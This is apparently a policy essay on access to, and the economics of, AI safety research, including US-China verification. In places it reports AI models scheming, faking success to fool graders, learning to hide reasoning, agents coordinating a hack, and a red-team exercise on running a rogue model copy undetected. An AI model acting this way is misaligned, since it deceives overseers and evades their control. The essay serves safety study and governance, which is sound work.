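# Governing AI Safety Research: Access, Responsibility and Shared Benefit

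## What AI safety research needs and who controls it

AI safety research is the study of how to find, measure and reduce the dangers of AI systems, and it includes testing particular models. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI, which can write text and computer code and do many other tasks. Some dangers come from people, who may use a model to break into computers or get help with a biological weapon. Others come from the model itself, which may deceive its users or get around the limits its developer set.

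Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the ideas behind their models first appeared in universities, but industry now dominates the research. Outsiders studying whether a new model is dangerous therefore depend on its developer for much of what they need.

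### Kinds of safety research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) is a broad overview of the field, with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. It divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures. For questions about access, it is more helpful to sort the work by what a researcher must obtain to do it.

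Testing a model usually requires less than any other kind of safety research. The researcher gives the model tasks and records what it does. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator (a person or organization that tests models but doesn't work for their developer), published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo looked for sabotage, strategic deception and "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals the developer does not want). It found no evidence that the risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than with earlier models.

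Studying a model's internals requires more access than asking it questions. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. A researcher who can read those numbers can look for patterns that accompany a given behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for an internal representation of "lying". Such methods can uncover behaviour that questions and answers alone miss.

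Other researchers change how developers train models. One simple method is to filter weapons-related material out of the text a model learns from. Casper and colleagues consider careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release.

A fourth kind of work studies how a company uses its models internally, often long before the public sees them. The evaluator METR did such a study with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. As the podcast host Robert Wiblin described it in May 2026, one researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of its model Claude and working out how to set up a rogue copy without getting caught. This kind of work examines the company as much as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that a model's risk depends partly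 on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and on how staff respond to a warning.

### The inputs and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Frontier developers mostly keep theirs secret and let outsiders send in questions and read the answers. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight.

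Outsiders can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts these models about four months behind the best closed models on the group's capabilities index, while Casper and colleagues estimate 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Some research on internals needs the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) judges closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. That may be right as a rule for science, but it is little help to someone who has to find out whether a particular closed model is dangerous, because an open model of similar ability may behave quite differently. Researchers also cannot repeat a model's training from its weights alone.

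Studying that history requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of its training. Frontier developers rarely release theirs. A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows what checkpoints can reveal. Late in training, a developer typically has an automated grader score the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

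Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's model o3 without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other on documents in which it rewards honesty. Then they gave every copy a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise of honesty. Among the late copies, the one trained on documents about rewards for finishing broke the promise 87 percent of the time and the other 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. The early copies broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, a gap of 16 points. The model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior far more later in training, a change that testing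 only the finished model could not have shown.

Developers also hold "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses a tester's request for help with a pathogen, the tester does not learn whether the model could have helped. The lack of refusal training makes helpful-only versions useful for such tests but also risky to lend. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one to conduct a cyberattack.

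Training records consist of the data, the graders and the scores they gave, transcripts of the model's attempts, and notes on what staff saw and changed during training. The developer holds all of them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why even the notes matter. If staff respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, and do this often enough, they may train it to hide the problem.

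Apollo also distinguishes two kinds of secret in these records. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can let an evaluator examine it on the developer's own machines and limit how much leaves. An algorithmic trick may fit into two sentences, which an evaluator can remember despite any network controls.

Computing power is the one input that frontier developers often get from someone else. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing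 and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A safety study needs a tiny fraction of that sum if it only queries a finished model, and much more if it has to retrain a large one.

The last input is people who know what changed during a training run, when, and why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers' own teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors bring independence, special expertise and a fresh perspective. Apollo, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, concedes that no third party can feasibly match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs.

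Outside evaluators hold private tests of their own, which lose their value once a developer can train a model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) conclude in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement for access has to protect the secrets of both developers and evaluators.

### The parties

Apart from the developers, governments that have set up an AI safety institute have the most influence. An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's is the AI Security Institute and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An international network links such bodies in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best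 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has completed its first guidance on how to evaluate models.

Nonprofits such as METR and other independent evaluators such as Apollo do similar work without a government's authority. They get access by agreement with each developer. Apollo, for instance, announced in November 2026 that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Official status does not necessarily bring better access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, lists the US government's own center alongside Apollo and METR as lacking the time and access for rigorous tests.

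Universities have many researchers but little computing power. Public facilities fill part of this gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets academics examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free, and Europe has a similar facility, but neither can supply the weights of closed models.

Nearly all states have no frontier developer, but their citizens use the models and bear the risks. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. Kenya is unusual because it has no frontier developer at home to regulate but belongs to the network of institutes, which gives it some voice in how governments test models.

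### Access, responsibility and benefit

A regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits that states and other parties use to manage a shared concern. Antarctica and the deep seabed each have one, but AI safety research has only pieces of one. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not spell out what that means in practice.

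A regime for governing this research would have to allocate access, responsibility and benefit. Access is the use of the research's inputs. Responsibility covers the duty to do the research and the duty to answer for any harm it causes. Benefit is whatever the research yields, including safer models, publications, skills and money.

Access, responsibility and shared benefit are often discussed together, but providing access does not settle the other two. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, but the release does not oblige anyone to study the model's dangers. Casper and colleagues describe removing the safeguards as relatively easy. If a stranger does this and uses the model to attack a hospital, the release does not determine who pays for the damage. It also does not determine whether the developer, or anyone else, is entitled to a share if a researcher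 finds a profitable technique while studying the weights.

Anyone can read what Højmark and colleagues found, and every developer can learn from it, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same o3 checkpoints unless OpenAI agrees.

### An invented case: the Kenyan team

This case is fictional, though each part has some parallel in real events. A team of eight at a Kenyan university asks a US frontier developer for six weeks of access to the training checkpoints of its newest model. The team wants to learn whether training rewards deception. It plans to give every checkpoint the same tasks, including some that the model cannot complete, and count how often each checkpoint reports failure and how often it falsely reports success. If false reports of success increase from one checkpoint to the next, something in the training between the two may be rewarding deception.

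The checkpoints would stay on the developer's servers, and the team would work on them remotely. The developer would still have to provide computing power and an engineer to explain what happened between checkpoints.

This is a large request by current standards. Six weeks is 30 working days, and under the European code at least 20 are appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Apollo and Britain's institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The developer has never worked with the team, has no legal duty to answer, and loses little by declining. Suppose it agrees anyway.

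In the fourth week, the team runs a test in which the model is supposed to place orders in an imitation online shop the team has built. A mistake in the set-up lets the model reach a real shop, where it places several hundred false orders, and the site goes down for a day. A more serious incident has already happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The shop's owner, who has no connection with the study, wants compensation and could seek it from the researchers who wrote the test, the university that employs them, or the developer whose model placed the orders from the developer's own servers.

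The study's method for detecting deception also helps the developer train models faster, which nobody had asked for. By comparing neighbouring checkpoints, the team traces the rise in faking to one short stretch of training. The developer's engineers look there and find a faulty grader that had been giving full marks for work the model never did. Once they repair it, training is no longer wasted on fooling the grader, and the next run reaches the same ability with less computing power.

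Apollo Research thinks a gain of this kind is possible, since catching a broken grader a few days early could save significant amounts of money, but it doubts that outsiders will often beat developers at debugging their own training. The Kenyan result would therefore be lucky, but still valuable. A one percent saving on a $1 billion training run is $10 million. No agreement gives the team, the university or Kenya a share of any savings. If the team publishes the method, other developers can use it to check their own models for deception and also to build more capable models sooner.

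## Is AI safety research a public good?

The term "global public good", which scientists and governments often apply to AI safety, fits some parts of the research much better than others. Every developer in the world could use the Kenyan team's method for detecting deception at the same time, but nobody else could use the computing time that went into finding it.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, as a cinema keeps out people without tickets. The international examples below come from Blomquist and colleagues, who examined the public-good idea at length in March 2025.

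| Kind of good | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the holder shut others out? | International example | Part of AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve | Computing time; expert labour |
| Common-pool | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | Published test suites |
| Club | No | Yes | Satellite networks | Unpublished findings; secret test suites; secret weights |
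| Public | No | No | A stable climate | Published findings; open weights; lower risk |

Computing time is a private good because an hour of chip time used for a safety test cannot also be used to train a model or answer customers. Gan (2026) builds an economic model of this conflict in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so more for safety means less for at least one of the others. In one simulation, a lab running at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts that to 51 percent. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but any lab with a limited stock of chips faces the same choice. Expert labour is just as rival, since an engineer who is explaining checkpoints to visitors cannot do other work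 at the same time.

A finding costs the same to discover whether one developer uses it or fifty do. While its owner keeps it secret, it is a club good, sometimes with only one member. Publication permanently makes it a public good, though a university without chips or trained staff may still be unable to do much with it.

Weights are also non-rival, since copying a file leaves the original intact. Supervised access to secret weights is more rival, because each visitor uses computing time and staff attention.

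Test suites are an unusual case because they can be overused, much as a fishery can. Anyone can use a published suite, but once a developer trains a model on it, others can no longer use it to test that model reliably.

The clearest public good from AI safety research is lower risk, especially from dangers that reach bystanders. If research stops a model from helping someone start a pandemic, it protects people in both Nairobi and San Francisco, and nobody can sell that protection to only one city. Other safety improvements are easier to sell. A model that makes fewer mistakes in contracts mainly protects the customers who use it for that work, and its developer can charge them for the improvement.

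### Why there may be too little of it

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A serious AI accident or attack could harm people in many countries, including people who had no part in causing it.
2. Research that makes such an event less likely protects all of them, and nobody can withhold the protection from those who did not pay.
3. Whoever pays for the research therefore bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.
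4. Companies and states decide what to spend by comparing their own costs with their own benefits.
5. No world authority can tax them to pay for the research.
6. So, unless they agree to share the cost, they will spend less on it than would be best for all of them.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that the costs of preparing for AI failures fall on those who have to slow development, limit where they deploy a model or pay for standby capacity, while the benefits spread across everyone else.

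The fourth step is open to doubt, because some people who run AI companies do care about strangers. But good intentions may not be enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the "unilateralist's curse", where having more well-meaning actors who each decide alone on imperfect knowledge makes it more likely that one of them does something harmful by mistake.

Suppose there are ten actors, some of them developers and some governments. One unit of safety research costs its buyer 1 and lowers risk by an amount worth 0.3 to each of the ten, including the buyer.

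An actor that buys a unit pays 1 and gets back 0.3, losing 0.7 whatever the other nine do, so nobody buys. Yet each unit would return 3 in total for a cost of 1. If all ten bought one, each would pay 1, receive 3 and come out 2 ahead. Even then, any one of them could come out 2.7 ahead by buying nothing and benefiting from the other nine units, which economists call free riding.

More generally, suppose a unit of research costs *c* and returns *r* to each of *n* actors. The unit is worth buying for the group if *nr* is greater than *c*, but no single actor will buy it if *r* is less than *c*. In the example, free riding blocks worthwhile research whenever the return to each actor is between 0.1 and 1. With a hundred actors, the range would start at 0.01.

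If one actor's return rises to 1.2 while the others stay at 0.3, that actor buys a unit because it gains a net 0.2. The other nine gain 0.3 each without paying, which is more than the buyer's net gain. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to supply it alone.

A privileged group can still end up with too little research. Suppose a second unit of research is less useful than the first, and is worth 0.9 to the large actor and 0.2 to each of the others. It would cost 1 and be worth 2.7 to the group as a whole, but the large actor would lose 0.1 by paying for it, so it stops after the first unit. The large actor also chooses what to study, and it has no particular reason to choose the dangers that worry the other nine.

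Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could play this role by setting and enforcing safety standards mainly for their own benefit, but warn that powers acting separately may set off more racing, undoing some of the benefit. The largest developers might also play this role, since a disaster that turned the public against AI would hurt them more than anyone else in the industry. That would help explain why companies pay for safety research at all, which the version with ten equal actors cannot explain.

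### How contributions add up

In the example, every unit of research counts the same, no matter who buys it. Real contributions can combine in at least three ways, each calling for a different set of participants.

The benefit of some safety work depends on the total contributed. Blomquist and colleagues compare the joint development of safety assessment standards to the campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals, which needed both countries that made the chemicals and countries that used them. Testing a model in many languages is a simpler case. A Kenyan team testing in Swahili can find problems that a Californian team would probably miss, and a hundred teams can cover more than ten can. It makes sense to include everyone who can contribute, but the work can continue if one of them doesn't take part.

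For other problems, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. If nine developers guard a dangerous model well but a tenth lets thieves copy a similar one, the thieves still get a dangerous model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the whole AI industry as exposed in this way, because one careless developer could bring disaster on all of them. Safety efforts therefore have to include every party that develops or runs dangerous models, even a hostile one. Stronger parties also have a selfish reason to pay for the precautions of weaker ones.

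This changes the incentives as well. Suppose each of the ten actors must pay 1 for basic precautions, and each gets 2 if all ten pay but nothing if any fails to. An actor that trusts the other nine will pay, because it comes out 1 ahead. If it doubts them, it may hold back, because one failure would leave it 1 behind. It can expect to gain from paying only if it thinks all nine others are more likely than not to pay. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 93 percent sure of each.

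*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI governance may be what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which the parties already want to contribute as long as others do. Taxation is the standard remedy for free riding, but parties in an assurance problem mostly need a way to check on one another, which the paper notes is hard with software.

In the remaining case, a single success is enough, because once one team finds and publishes a result, nobody needs to find it again. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. It may then be best to concentrate money and computing power on the few strongest teams, though several attempts are worth paying for if nobody knows which will succeed. Everyone else needs access to the result more than a role in the research. The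 owner may hesitate to release it if the same method also makes models more capable.

So even if AI safety is a global public good, that does not by itself imply that every country should take part in all of the research. The argument for taking part is clearest for weakest-link problems, and even then it applies only to countries where someone develops or runs the relevant models.

### Who uses the phrase, and for what

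The best-known statement is the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. The scientists argued that global governance is needed because the risks are global, and they asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. They met in Venice in September 2024, and according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the participants and signatories included people from Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Singapore's AI safety institute.

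The signatories proposed an international body to coordinate emergency preparations, a duty on developers to show that powerful models are safe before deploying them, and global funds for independent safety research. Two versions of the text differ on the size of the funds. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a third. Neither version specifies how governments, philanthropists and companies should share the cost.

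Two months earlier, Chinese government and academic institutions had released a report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues describe it as mainly about the ability to govern AI, including shared knowledge and policies that countries can learn from one another. It covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, whereas the Venice scientists concentrated on catastrophe.

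*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, described pooled scientific knowledge as a public good. It recommended an international scientific panel to report annually on AI's capabilities and risks. World leaders approved such a panel in principle at a UN summit in September 2024, according to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The panel's first assessment came out in July 2026, and UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes the Secretary-General welcoming it. A free report like this fits the economist's definition of a public good well, since any government can read it without leaving less for others. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed in September 2024, also emphasized shared scientific understanding.

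Others use the phrase much more loosely. China Daily (2024) called China's proposal for governing AI "an important public good that China offers the world". At the Shanghai conference a year later, Premier Li Qiang argued that AI itself should be an international public good, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had helped convene the Venice meeting, said much the same about advanced AI in a talk summarized in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

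These last two statements would be wrong as descriptions of AI. Developers routinely shut people out of their best models, and the chips that run them are rival goods, since capacity used by one person is unavailable to others. Li and Bengio were saying how the world ought to treat AI, a political position that needs a separate argument.

Blomquist and colleagues, who work in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, recommend no particular policy. They distinguish the good, which might be safe AI systems or human control over them, from the tools that help provide it, such as standards, tests and expertise. People can withhold the tools even when they cannot exclude others from the resulting safety. This distinction answers some but not all of the objections to the phrase "public good".

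### Objections

Calling safety everyone's concern may give the few developers and states able to act an excuse not to, a worry that Blomquist and colleagues raise themselves. They suggest starting with national rules and building up to international ones, as happened with nuclear power, where the accident at Three Mile Island changed American safety practice before it contributed to international standards. Olson's analysis also directs attention to the few with the means and motive to act alone.

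Neither reply fully answers the objection. A developer that tests its own dangerous model is not giving humanity a gift, just as a factory that stops poisoning a river is not giving the town one. Free-riding arguments explain why research on shared problems is underfunded, but they are a poor guide to what a company owes the people it puts at risk.

A second complaint is that the word "global" obscures how unequal the parties are. In climate talks, critics objected to uniform duties for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, and poorer countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their growth. Safety requirements could similarly slow the use of AI in poor countries, which have had little say in AI governance. The UN advisory body counted 118 countries that were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven that were party to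 all of them.

Some people reply that safe AI will eventually enrich everyone, but Blomquist and colleagues understandably doubt that developing countries can safely rely on that promise. The economic definition of a public good implies that everyone can enjoy the good but doesn't specify who should pay for it, so it is compatible with unequal contributions.

Companies might also invest less if others expect them to give away what they find. In the earlier example, suppose the large actor is a developer, and 0.9 of its return of 1.2 comes from having a finding that its competitors lack. If it has to publish, its return drops to 0.3 and it stops paying for the research. But if the 1.2 comes from avoiding a disaster that would ruin its own business, publishing doesn't reduce its return and the research continues.

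Safety findings probably differ in how much they are worth as secrets. OpenAI took part in the published study of its o3 checkpoints without any duty to do so, which suggests that some are worth little. For those worth more, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a compromise in which an international safety project would publish its safety insights, while its member states would jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

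The last objection is that much safety research is in practice a club good, because developers keep it to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues can answer that lower risk remains a public good even when every tool behind it is secret, and that restricted techniques tend to spread through the field over time. This answer defends the claim that safety is a public good but abandons the claim that safety research is one. Secrecy also limits the good a finding does, since other developers could use it without making its owner less safe.

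Club goods can help with free riding, however. The Venice scientists suggested that states might make access to their markets depend on meeting global safety standards. In the example with ten equal actors, suppose market access is worth 0.8 to each and only those who buy a unit of research get it. A buyer now receives 0.3 in lower risk and 0.8 in trade for a cost of 1, so all ten buy. The scheme depends on governments with large markets being willing to close them to a developer that does not pay, at some cost to themselves.

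## Which safety research can rivals share?

Once a safety finding is public, everyone can use it, including companies and countries that its authors would rather not help. This often does no harm, but it becomes a problem when the research also makes AI systems more capable, or when researchers need very capable systems to do the research. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement.

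### Two forms of entanglement

Some safety research makes systems more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. This improves both the model's ability to follow people's wishes and its performance. A developer that shares such a method with a rival passes on both improvements.

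Other safety research requires a capable model. Scalable oversight, for instance, uses AI to help people supervise models whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check alone. To test whether it works on the strongest models, a team needs access to one. The published result may reveal little about how to build such a model, but a rival that joins the research needs access to the model itself.

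A plan for handling incidents sets out who shuts down a misbehaving model, whom they notify and what records they keep. Following the plan does not make the model smarter, and a company can write one without owning a frontier model.

Whole fields are harder to sort. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability, the study of a model's internals, as an example of safety research entangled with capabilities, but later list interpretability tools among the work that might be credibly separate. Both can be right, because the field includes tools that flag a model's lies and tools that help engineers find which part of a model to improve. It therefore makes more sense to judge individual projects.

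### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and 21 colleagues assessed four areas of research for four risks of cooperating with rivals. Cooperation could make the world's best AI systems more capable or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets outside AI. For example, researchers need to know where a country's networks are weak to estimate what an AI hacker could do to them. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

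| Research area | Advances the best AI systems | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

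Verification means checking a claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that, which reveals less than working out what data the developer used. Rivals can also agree beforehand on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The remaining risks come mostly from the checking. Inspectors in a data centre may learn about its security systems, and a rival that helped build the tools may have left itself a way to fake compliance. The authors suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

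Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest grade for every risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to serve their own interests, but that does not require anyone to reveal secrets.

Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software, is the riskiest of the four areas. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model, although partners on a shared system have some chance of noticing. Simple software for running tests is much safer to share.

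Evaluations are tests of what models can do. Good testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also make the model more useful. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some models. Tests for hacking or weapons skills may also contain knowledge that governments keep secret, and anyone trying to build a dangerous model can use these tests to measure progress. Tests for false or biased content have fewer of these problems.

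The authors conclude that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols, but they do not advise against the other two areas. Their conclusion is expert judgement, backed by reasoning and historical examples. They ran no experiments, did not measure how much past projects had leaked, and call their grades preliminary. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the grades are weak evidence of what China would consider risky.

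The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. This favours protocols, which are safe to share largely because rivals learn little new from them. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) argues that some of the most valuable exchanges between the United States and China would concern how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control. Bucknall and colleagues consider these evaluations the most sensitive.

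*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that even verification research could guide people who want to evade the checks.

### Verification between the United States and China

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how far the United States and China could check each other's promises about AI. The team, drawn from China, the United States and Europe, starts from the lessons of past cooperation.

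The best-known precedents for this kind of checking come from the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests on each other's territory, which helped advance arms control agreements. The two countries also worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda concludes from this history that technical work should begin even when a political agreement looks unlikely. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also stresses how much depends on tedious definitions.

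Shih and colleagues likewise examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "This data centre ran no training job above an agreed size between January and June" can be checked, while "We train powerful models carefully" is too vague.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples of each: audits and whistleblower protection, cryptographic records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that produces evidence of how a developer used it. Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. An auditor can read a company's documents but cannot see what a chip computed. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular computation took place, but not that the company ran no others elsewhere. Monitoring data centres might reveal any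 others.

The paper explores possibilities but does not show that any of them works between these two countries. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and the authors expect that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the 2025 comparison, so the papers' shared interest in verification is not entirely independent evidence for it.

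*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what either would do after catching the other cheating.

Some promises need little checking because each side already wants to keep them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each side already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

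*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Notification requires less of them than verification, because each government decides what to disclose.

### Arguments for secrecy and for openness

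The argument for restricting research is that nobody can take back a published method. If it makes training cheaper, a rival can use the savings to build a stronger model. The rival might have found the method anyway, but RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Working together can also reveal more than anyone intended. A visiting researcher who came to study deception may leave knowing how the laboratory organizes its training. People can also present capabilities work as safety research, a practice Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". They may even do so sincerely, since making a model more reliable is both a reasonable safety goal and a way to sell more of it.

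Supporters of openness answer that secret research gets less scrutiny. Rivalry can make outside checks hard to arrange, even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Publication lets others look for errors without such a deal. It also helps them avoid repeating mistakes, because a developer that reads about a faulty grader can inspect its own before the next training run.

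Openness can protect a country from its rival's accidents, too. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for Americans. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, which is not true of every AI safety technique.

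RAND's point about time applies to both sides of this argument. If secrecy keeps a method from a rival for nine months, the rival's models also lack its protection during that time. Whether to share a method therefore depends on how much it would speed up the rival's work and how likely it is to prevent a serious accident.

### The Kenyan method

The Kenyan team's method is entangled in both ways, because the team needed a very capable model and its result also made training cheaper. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. If a rival were growing that fast and publication cut the cost of its training run by one percent, the saving would be worth less than three days of growth. A 20 percent saving would be worth about two months, which is closer to the kind of lead that worries RAND. If the rival could only double its computing power each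 year, perhaps because it had trouble buying chips, the same savings would be worth about five days and four months, respectively.

On the other hand, a rival that uses the method may discover that its own model has learned to fake success. That matters to people in other countries if the model later runs a hospital's computers or reports on whether another AI system is safe. The case for publishing looks strong if the saving is around one percent, but the case for delay is much better at 20 percent.

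Either way, the team can describe the method without describing the developer's grader or the details of the repair, so it can publish the method without revealing many of the developer's secrets. The developer should give little weight to the word "safety" in the team's proposal, because someone who only wanted to cut training costs could have proposed the same comparison. It would do better to consider what a competitor could do with the method.

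### Between secrecy and publication

Staged release means sharing a finding in steps, with time in between to see how people use it. The Kenyan team could begin with a warning that faulty graders may teach models to fake success. It could then give the method to AI safety institutes and other developers' safety teams, and publish the full paper six months later. Security researchers do something similar when they report a software flaw to its maker and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing.

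The delay helps only if the early recipients act on what they learn. It may also be shorter than planned, since a good engineer could guess the method from the warning. For talks between governments, ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a similar progression, from information sharing that demands little of either side to real technical cooperation.

Trusted intermediaries see more than either rival would show the other, and pass on only what both have agreed to release. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using them to spread safety advances without sensitive technical details. The Kenyan team could act as an intermediary by studying American and Chinese models, telling each developer where its own model began to fake success, and publishing only the overall pattern. Both developers would have to trust the team, and thieves could target it. The team's members would also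 remember a training trick simple enough to describe in two sentences when they moved from one developer to the other.

Rivals can also share test results without sharing the tests. One way to do this is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data private even during processing. An evaluator supplies encrypted questions and a developer supplies an encrypted model. The hardware runs a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed result, such as a score, so the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions.

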